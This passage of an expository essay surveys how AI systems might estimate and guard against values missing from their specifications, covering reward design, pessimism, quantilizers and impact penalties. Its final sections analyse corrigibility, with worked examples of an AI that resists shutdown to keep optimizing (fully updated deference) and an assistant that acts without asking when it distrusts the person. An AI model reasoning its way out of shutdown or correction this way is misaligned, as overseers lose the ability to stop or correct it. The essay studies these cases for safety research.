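Most of the difference comes from α and θ, which the agent chose before seeing any corrections. The record can still be evidence against a bad choice. De Morgan's rule predicts about six kinds, but the owners raised 60. The record also helps in choosing α, because under the Pitman–Zabell rule the share of kinds seen only once approaches α as observations accumulate. For the robot that share is 30/60, which is why α = 0.5 gives nearly the same answer as Good–Turing.

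The choice of rule still matters after 2,000 corrections, when the chance of something new would be about 1 per cent under the Ewens rule with these parameters and about 5 per cent under the Pitman–Zabell rule. All three rules imply that new kinds will keep turning up for ever, at a falling rate. An agent that follows one of them can estimate the chance of meeting an unlisted value, but it has assumed from the start that the number of such values is unlimited.

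Schipper derives the parameters from bets. After 200 draws, an agent who follows De Morgan's rule and is indifferent to risk would pay up to 1 for a bet that pays 201 if the next object is new. With the last row's parameters and 60 different objects seen so far, she would pay up to 31 for the same bet. An observer can infer her beliefs from such choices, but an AI's designers need to know what the AI should believe.

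### Is the next case like the last ones?

Good–Turing assumes that the corrections are independent draws from fixed probabilities. Schipper's condition about order is slightly weaker. For example, seeing one object twice and then a new one must be as likely as seeing one object and then a different one twice. Both assumptions require future cases to arise in the same way as past ones.

A robot that learns from its corrections violates this assumption. Suppose it never repeats a mistake that an owner has corrected. About 170 of the next 200 corrections would have been about familiar concerns. Those corrections no longer happen, so all the remaining ones are about new concerns. The share of new concerns rises from 15 to 100 per cent even though the robot behaves better than before. Developers can avoid this error by counting new concerns per errand instead of per correction.

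The record also depends on who supplied it. The 15 per cent applies to the next correction from the same sort of household, so if no wheelchair user owns one of these robots, it doesn't allow for concerns about blocked doorways. Owners who dislike complaining contribute less than others. The danger that the robot's lawnmower poses to a hedgehog enters the record only if an owner notices and minds. Statisticians have extended the method to some data that are not independent, such as sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. That may help when ten complaints come from one noisy party, but it doesn't account for people who were never in the sample.

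A search for the best plan can make the estimate badly wrong even if the values and the people stay the same. Suppose that 15 per cent of workable plans for an errand would harm something the robot's model doesn't represent. If the robot takes the first workable plan it finds, it does such harm in 15 per cent of errands. If it compares 20 independent plans, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is harmful. Ignoring an unlisted value often makes a plan quicker or cheaper, so the harmful plan is likely to score well and the robot may choose it nearly every time. An AI that redesigns an economy will also create situations that nobody has had the chance to correct.

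The method can be inaccurate even in much easier conditions. *Forking* (2026) used a language model's training text to estimate how often a familiar context would be followed by something that had never followed it, then compared the estimate with separate text. The estimate closely matched how the rate of new continuations changed with the context's frequency, but it was too low overall.

A rule that Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 gives a higher figure. It sets the chance of novelty at (k + δ/2)/(T + δ), where δ is a positive number the agent chooses. If δ is 2, the chance for the robot is 61/202, or 30 per cent. The rule treats "new or not" as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, so an early discovery counts as much as a recent one. As Schipper points out, the rule violates the condition about order, and Kuipers may not have been thinking of repeated draws under similar conditions. It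 might therefore suit an AI whose circumstances keep changing, though they may not change at the rate the rule implies.

### What counts as one value?

Counting the kinds of concern that came up only once requires deciding which corrections are of the same kind. Biologists have fairly settled ways to tell butterfly species apart, but values don't come already divided into kinds. "Don't put the clock on the radiator" and "Don't keep the mop in that vase" could be two concerns, or one concern about belongings. If the developers merge 20 of the 30 one-off concerns into kinds that came up several times, the estimated missing mass falls from 15 to 5 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if they treated every correction as unique, and zero if they grouped them all under "things owners mind".

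Catalogues of values have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' list of values came from Claude's conversations. With a count for each value, a developer could quickly compute a missing mass, but the result would depend on whether the list treated honesty and candour as separate values. It would also describe the values Claude expresses, which may differ from what people value.

A practical way to tell whether two corrections reflect the same concern is to ask whether a robot that had learned from one would have got the other case right. The clock and the vase are then one concern for a robot that generalizes well and two for a robot that doesn't. Developers can apply this test without sorting corrections into concerns, by hiding some of them, training the robot on the rest and checking how many of the hidden mistakes it would still make. The result measures the gaps in one model, which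 is closer to what an AI needs than a count of human values, but its reliability still depends on the sample of corrections.

### How people judge what a list leaves out

Designers could also ask people how much a specification leaves out. Research on a similar task, which began in the 1970s, suggests that the answers would be much too low. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Some participants saw this version, and others saw one with three branches removed. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

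Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far people fell short:

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
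| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from estimates by people who saw the full tree, so it tests consistency and not knowledge of cars. The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Because of the warning in the instructions, participants knew that something was probably missing, which was the first requirement of Armstrong's proposal, but they still underestimated how much. Their task was also easier than assessing a value specification, because most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and would have recognized the missing branch at once.

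An AI could try to correct for this bias, much as the robot in the gridworld corrected its owners' estimates, but the correction needed varies from group to group. The students' figures were too low by a factor of 3.3 in one group and 2.7 in the other, and the mechanics' by a factor of about 2. An AI that had learned the factor of 3.3 from students and applied it to the mechanics would raise their figure of 21.5 per cent to 72 per cent, far above the correct 44 per cent.

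Expertise seems to help. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the shortfall in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). People could easily trust a specification from a well-known AI company in the same way.

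Even experts who know that an estimate is too confident may be unable to correct it. Slovic and colleagues describe a large American study of the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 was certain that its margins of error were too small, but could not "say by how much".

### Learning from a record of being wrong

Another approach is to count failures instead of using the list. About one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues. That figure includes failures from causes the engineers never considered, so using it already allows for unknown unknowns. This approach works because people have built many dams and can tell when one has failed.

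*Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) formalizes reasoning from such a record. In its model, a player in a game cannot deduce that there are things she is unaware of, but she can find support for that belief by induction. Historical induction supports a statement that she has believed true in the past and never believed false. Induction over individuals supports a statement that holds for at least some people and is false for nobody. The player remembers discovering moves she had missed, and she sees other players overlook moves that are obvious to her, so both kinds of induction suggest that she is missing something now.

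This gives an AI a reason to believe the gap exists, but no estimate of its size. People can discover that their list of values was incomplete, but they can hardly confirm that it is complete, because a careless search also finds nothing new. Their past discoveries would therefore still suggest that something was missing even after the last value was on the list. An AI that also recorded how long it had searched without finding anything could at least tell whether discoveries were becoming rarer.

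The moral history of human societies is the longest record of missing values. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two arguments that our society is probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it.

One argument is that there are many ways to be wrong. Someone might be 95 per cent confident that the present prison system is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about abortion law, world poverty and a dozen other issues. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Williams thinks the true figure is higher, because a full list would be much longer and because some of the possible errors exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance would be 75 per cent. But if the judgments all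 depended on a single assumption, so that they were either all right or all wrong, it would be only 5 per cent.

The result also depends on how someone divides the issues. With 50 independent items instead of 15, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 54 to 92 per cent. Fischhoff and colleagues found something similar with the fault tree, where people gave a branch more weight when the researchers presented it as two. Every item on Williams's list is also a known unknown, because somebody has already raised the question. Williams adds that there may be a catastrophe nobody has thought of, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

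The other argument does apply to values nobody has thought of. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought acceptable. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are right, Williams's generation is the first to find them obvious. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that generation were also the first to have no moral errors left to discover. This history is evidence of how much a gap could matter as well as how likely one is, since the values that past societies overlooked often concerned the lives and freedom of millions.

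The strength of the induction depends on the number of independent cases. Williams, who is not a historian, describes the survey of the past as largely an impression. Societies also inherit blind spots from one another. If 100 independent societies all had serious blind spots, the rule for a coin with unknown bias would give a 99 per cent chance that the next society has them too. If inheritance reduces these to the equivalent of five independent cases, the chance is still 86 per cent. Williams accepts that the pattern may end one day, but expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

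The argument also assumes that there are moral facts a society can be wrong about. A commenter on a later blog post, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, objected that there is "no one true reference frame". People a century from now may condemn us, but only by their own standards. If so, part of the historical record shows that people's values changed, not that they discovered what they had left out. An AI could still use the record to predict that people will one day reject some of what they now ask for. But if its specification is meant to capture what people value today, an estimate based on moral history would overestimate the missing part.

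## How should an AI act when it knows that something is missing?

An AI that can estimate how much its specification leaves out still needs a rule that makes it more cautious about some actions than others, even though it can't name the value at risk. The rules researchers have proposed rely on something the AI does know, such as where its designers tested the reward, what a mentor would do, how people usually behave, or which goals an action would make unachievable.

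### Trusting a reward only where its designers tested it

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence about those situations only. They assume that designers are likely to write a proxy W if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

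P(W | true values, training environment) ∝ exp(β × the true value of the behaviour W produces there),

where β measures how good the designers are at the job.

Suppose the designers of the household robot could have written either W, which counts only steps, or a version that adds a ten-point penalty for breaking a vase. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that vases matter. If the designers tested it in a room without vases, both versions would have produced the same six-step route, so their choice of W is no evidence about whether vases matter, and the probability stays at 0.2. If a vase stood on the straight route during the tests and they still chose W, the probability falls to about 0.01 (taking β as 0.5). Leaving something out is therefore evidence of indifference only if the designers would have seen the consequences.

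"Inverse Reward Design" tests this in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants her robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but she forgets that lava might exist. Her training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The new maps are 5 per cent lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through the lava. A robot that uses the paper's method works out that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so it doesn't know whether lava is bad, harmless or good.

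If the robot maximizes expected reward, this uncertainty won't keep it out of the lava, because the good and bad possibilities can cancel out. The researchers added a risk-averse planner that samples possible weights and picks the route with the best worst-case score. Routes through lava have a very low worst-case score, so the robot goes around. In the experiments, this robot entered lava far less often than one that took its reward function literally.

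A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. If the designers happen to describe one option with all its features at zero, that option scores zero under every set of weights, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. The best of the three reference points the researchers tried was the average set of features that Alice's reward would have produced on her own maps. With this reference point, the robot falls back on what it would have done in familiar terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists comparison with baseline features among several ways to plan cautiously.

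In the simplest experiments, the robot had a variable for lava that was always zero during training, which made lava a known unknown. The researchers then removed that variable and described each square with 50 numbers, which formed a different pattern for lava than for dirt, grass or the target. A robot that used these numbers directly still avoided lava, because a reward function that penalized the new pattern was as likely as Alice's. The robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the true reward also became harder to infer.

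The robot therefore doesn't need the concept of lava, but lava has to look different from everything else, and some reward function in the robot's hypothesis space has to penalize that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubted that each square's colour values would be enough. A household robot whose sensors register a glass vase as bare floor, for example, will drive over it without hesitating.

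The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would go around a giant pot of gold for the same reason it goes around lava. The researchers expected that the best use of the robot's uncertainty would be to ask the designer further questions. The method also assumes that designers make fairly simple mistakes. If the robot breaks a vase in testing and the designer doesn't notice, the robot will learn that vases are worthless.

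### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to an agent that is learning how its whole environment works. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and its rewards, which range from 0 to 1. It adds models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds β (a different β from Alice's). It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

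| World-model | Probability | Reward for the familiar route | Reward for a new short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models, so the short cut is worth at least 0.8 and the agent takes it. If β is 0.95, it also considers the third model and keeps to the familiar route. The agent can respect a value it can't name because the third model doesn't have to include a reason why the short cut is worthless.

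An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers and the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the estimate for the mentor is 0.7, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random amount is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers one time in ten. In a new situation, the agent's worst case usually drops while its estimate for the mentor stays higher, so it defers more often. If its worst case is zero whatever it does, it always defers.

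Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. To see why, imagine a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. As long as the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The chance that the agent ever causes the event without the mentor is at most

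(1 − β) / (the prior probability of that model).

This can require extreme pessimism. If the prior probability is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. The agent then has to take many far-fetched models seriously. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, because experience raises the probability of the true world-model and of the model that matches it.

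The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The first assumption is fairly harmless in theory if the agent considers every computable world-model, but no real agent could do that. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The guarantee also covers only events that a program of limited complexity can recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. As with lava that looks like grass, a loss that leaves no trace in the record isn't covered.

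The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the first more often. But relying on precedent has drawbacks. An unprecedented cure counts against an action as much as an unprecedented disaster does, and once the mentor has broken one vase, the theorem no longer applies to breaking others.

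Developers can use a rougher kind of pessimism with language models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, started with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the answer's score. These are the percentages of correct answers when the system chose from 512 candidates:

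| Test | Reward model only | Typicality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. On the other two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. This result is encouraging because nobody had to list the reward model's faults. But the "true reward" measured only whether an answer was correct, so the experiment can't show whether typical answers also fit values that people have never stated.

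### Choosing from what people already do

People walk around vases without having listed them as valuable. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses this kind of unspoken knowledge. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a version that ranks examples of human behaviour by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it picks whichever human action scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this random choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

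A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as people do. So if people's ordinary behaviour causes an average of k points of harm that the proxy doesn't count, the quantilizer causes an average of at most k/q. This holds for any kind of harm, provided that the proxy never underrates an action.

Suppose people run an errand in a thousand equally common ways, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. One of the ways does 100 points of hidden harm, so k is 0.1.

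| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Greatest hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 (the top-scoring way) | about 10 | 100 | about −90 |

The guarantee is highest, at about 8.6, when q is roughly one in seven. Designers need to know k to find this q, so they still have to estimate the missing part. But they need only the average harm in ordinary behaviour, which is less information than a list of values.

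The guarantee gets weaker if people's habits also do good that the proxy doesn't measure. For example, half the ways of running an errand might include a chat with a lonely neighbour, worth 10 hidden points, while the other half do 10 points of hidden harm. Ordinary behaviour then does no net harm on average. But if the harmful ways are quicker, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 will choose only from those and do 10 points of harm every time. Carey proved that if there is no upper limit on such hidden benefits, the quantilizer loses its guarantee.

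Long plans are another problem, because an agent that doubles the probability of an unusual action at each of 20 steps can make the whole sequence about a million times more likely than it was among people. New tasks may have no record of human behaviour, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from.

Carey tried quantilizers in three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent in all three games. One of them clearly beat plain imitation in the leaning game, but in the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. Yet the theory guaranteed good results only in one of those other two games.

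In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-N sampling is a similar, practical method, since it returns any answer at most N times as often as the original model would. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how large N should be in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They proved that, for a broad class of such methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. When it rises and then falls, their algorithm finds the best place to stop. But the algorithm needs examples scored with the true reward, and nobody can supply those scores for a value they haven't thought of.

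Limiting an agent's optimization also reduces its performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that weakening an agent's search uniformly is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones. The report describes a more promising option, limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes, which can leave its performance on short tasks intact.

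### Keeping other goals within reach

Breaking a vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this to protect values that nobody has listed. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent some extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in attainable value / total attainable value after doing nothing).

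Suppose the household robot's extra goals are arranging flowers, keeping the floor clear and reaching the kitchen. Suppose also that if it did nothing now, it could later score 10 on each.

| Action | Flowers | Clear floor | Kitchen | Reward | Adjusted reward (λ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| The way round | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

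The robot goes around the vase, although none of the three goals is to avoid breaking vases. Turner and colleagues went further and generated the extra goals at random. In one of their simulated rooms, the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. Five random goals were enough to stop the agent from doing this. The researchers would have needed an enormous number if the ability to reach one goal had little to do with the ability to reach another.

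The agent's behavior depends on what it compares its actions with. An agent that compares everything with the starting state will oppose even changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In the experiments, such an agent stopped a pallet that was already on its way to someone. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it had never acted has an incentive to undo its own work. After rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and collecting its reward, it put the vase back to be destroyed, because the vase would have broken without it. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this comparison and an accurate model for looking several steps ahead, their agent behaved well in all five test rooms, while an ordinary agent did so in only two.

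Preserving options works for harms that affect what the agent could do later. A robot that reads a private letter and puts it back, however, can pursue every extra goal as well as before, so it gets almost no penalty. The penalty is also based on the agent's options, which may differ from people's. A robot that locks its owner out of the kitchen but keeps the key loses none of its own options. And if the robot's model doesn't represent vases, no extra goal can depend on them.

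A large penalty also stops useful work. In the test rooms, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 finished the task.

### Leaving some options unranked

All the rules so far end with a score for every option. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that an AI should be able to leave some options unranked. One of their examples is an online shop deciding whether to refund a customer. Suppose the AI scores the options on two values that it can't convert into each other:

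| Option | Money | Fairness to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | −20 | 10 |
| Pay for the return, then decide | −12 | 6 |
| Refuse at once | 0 | −10 |
| Pay for the return, then refuse anyway | −2 | −12 |

The AI can reject the last option because refusing at once is better on both counts. It doesn't rank the other three, so it can ask a person to choose.

Benavoli and colleagues also show the problem with researchers forcing people to rank options they find incomparable. Someone who finds a refund and a refusal incomparable may choose one today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes people can rank everything will treat the change as a mistake and conclude that the person is less rational than they are, which could make it less willing to defer to them.

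This approach handles conflicts between values the AI already represents, but it doesn't reveal new ones. A designer could have the AI leave any option with unfamiliar features unranked, but the AI would then need a way to recognize those features, as in Lavaland. An agent that decides one step at a time can also go wrong when options are unranked. It might pay for the return, still be unable to rank a refund against a refusal, and then refuse. Each step seemed acceptable, but together they are the option it should have rejected. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans and remember what it turned down.

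### What written specifications ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic gives its language model similar advice in words. It acknowledges that the document leaves many questions open and that parts may later look wrong. Where the text needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, in light of its explanations and wider intentions. Claude would then be treating the text as evidence of what its writers meant, much as Inverse Reward Design treats a reward function.

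Anthropic also wants Claude to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour, which resembles choosing from what people already do. It advises Claude to consider pausing for human confirmation just before a destructive action. When waiting would waste a lot of time, Claude should look for a way to ask someone its question while it keeps working, or make easily reversible choices.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asks models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. If two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI also asks models working on their own to keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to undo.

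These documents cover more kinds of situation than any of the formal rules, because a model that understands language can recognize a breach of privacy without an extra goal or a penalty term. But they offer no guarantee, and they work only if the model notices that something is at stake, which some agents in the simulated iPhone tests failed to do. Training also shapes the model's judgment about which reading is best, so a value that its developers consistently overlooked may be missing from both that judgment and the text.

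### Would such an AI ever act?

A common objection to all these rules is that a sufficiently careful AI would never do anything. Something may always be missing from its model of human values, and whatever it does, someone can imagine a value that the action would harm.

But the same argument counts against doing nothing. A robot that stops in the middle of the room may leave its owner without needed medicine, and a self-driving car can't safely stop in the fast lane. If the AI takes every imaginable value equally seriously, all its options, including inaction, have terrible worst cases. Inaction is the cautious choice only when designers have reason to think it is safe in that setting.

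One view is that the AI should ask, as long as the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose a robot loses 6 points by taking the direct route and 10 by taking a detour, and the direct route has a probability p of doing 10 points of harm. If the robot asks, it can take the direct route when that is harmless and the detour when it isn't.

| Probability of harm p | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Most a question is worth |
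|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.10 | 6.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 8.00 | 6.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.40 | 10.00 | 7.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.80 | 10.00 | 9.20 | 0.80 |

If a question causes the owner one point of annoyance, the robot should ask only in the second and third cases. It doesn't have to know which value is at stake, because it can describe its route and ask whether anyone minds. The owner can then think of the vase. This works less well for an AI with a complicated plan, because the person may not foresee the harm either.

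Another reply is that the AI can act freely in familiar cases. A robot that has fetched a thousand cups without anyone complaining has little reason to ask about the next one, and Cohen and Hutter's agent asks less and less for a similar reason. But an action that is familiar to each robot can have new effects when many robots take it at once. Ten million robots that all buy the cheapest milk on the same morning could empty the shops, even though one robot doing so would affect hardly anyone.

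Designers can also accept a certain rate of loss in advance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) increase the weight of the penalty on lost options after every loss, which makes the agent more cautious, and reduce it slightly after every harmless action. With a target loss rate of 5 per cent, one loss raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it. In the long run, the loss rate doesn't exceed the target, provided that enough caution prevents losses. But somebody has to notice a loss before the agent can respond to it, so harm to a value nobody has thought of may count as a harmless action.

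Limiting an average rate also guards poorly against rare disasters. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) therefore proposes two limits, one on the probability of an unacceptable outcome and one on the average loss in the worst cases. A system simulates many possible futures for each policy, rejects the policies that exceed either limit, and compares expected utility among the rest. As Duffey acknowledges, setting such limits is itself a value judgment. The simulations also record only the kinds of harm that someone has built into them. If the simulated room contains no vases, a thousand errands without a broken vase don't show that the system will avoid breaking one.

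## Does knowing of the gap make an AI accept correction?

Even a careful AI will sometimes do things that people object to, and they will want to stop or change it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets them. An AI that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. An AI that is unsure what people value might treat their wish to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

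### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action with value U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. It wants whatever is best for the person, so they share these payoffs:

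| The robot | The person switches it off | The person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Announces its plan and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the switch only when U is negative, so a robot that waits avoids all the bad outcomes without losing any good ones.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

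In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{E(U | U > 0) × P(U > 0), E(−U | U < 0) × P(U < 0)}.

For the hotel, this is 8, the smaller of 18 and 8. The value is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking.

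### When the person might be wrong

The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. A robot has no reason to preserve a switch that lightning might trip at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. For the confident assistant, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so it books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. For the assistant with the range from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so it books without asking only if ε is above about 31 per cent. Uncertainty about values makes the assistant much more tolerant of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that when people make mistakes,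 some uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone.

But designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose a useful plan to propose. Neth also points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values exactly. If Alice can be wrong, the assistant's willingness to ask depends on its prior over her values, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

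Some rules for acting cautiously can remove an AI's reason to ask. According to Neth, agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use sets of probability distributions, sometimes prefer to avoid information. Suppose the assistant judges each option only by its worst case. Booking could be worth −10, and so could asking, since Alice might approve by mistake. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant does nothing and never learns what she wanted.

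### What happens when the AI has finished learning?

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about the person's values only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*.

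In the worked example, an AI believes the true utility function is U₁, U₂ or U₃, each with a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is right and would pursue something close to it on their own. It begins to optimize mostly for U₁, and the programmers move towards the off switch, so the AI concludes that U₁ is wrong and U₂ and U₃ are equally likely.

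If m is the AI's best compromise between U₂ and U₃, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if each function were the true one, the AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

As an invented example, suppose the AI can score 100 on either function but would then score 0 on the other. An even compromise scores 50 on both. People are less capable and would score 60 on whichever function is true.

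| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ alone, or to U₃ alone | 50 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is true, then optimize it | up to 100 |

The AI lets the programmers turn it off when the last row is left out, even though they are worse at optimizing than it is. When the row is included, the AI resists unless it would lose more than 40 points by learning. People are useful to the AI because of what they know, and it can get that knowledge without giving up control. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will finish.

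*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

If designers made the AI believe that no observation could tell it whether U₂ or U₃ is true, it wouldn't treat people's behaviour as evidence, so it would have no reason to defer to them. An AI that can't reduce its uncertainty any further maximizes the weighted average of its candidates, so it resists shutdown like an AI with a fixed goal.

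### Is this an argument against value uncertainty?

Ivan Vendrov thought that the example was weak evidence against giving an AI uncertainty about values. In the original version, people's true values are not among U₁, U₂ and U₃, so the AI gives them zero probability from the start. Anyone who favours value uncertainty would agree that this is fatal. If U₂ is what people really want, however, the AI that avoids shutdown discovers this and scores 100 by people's own standards, when they would have managed only 60. If the AI wrongly concludes that shutdown would be worse for them, it has made an ordinary mistake, which a more capable AI should make less often. A commenter replied that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule the AI uses to infer values, and a more capable AI would follow a bad rule just as faithfully.

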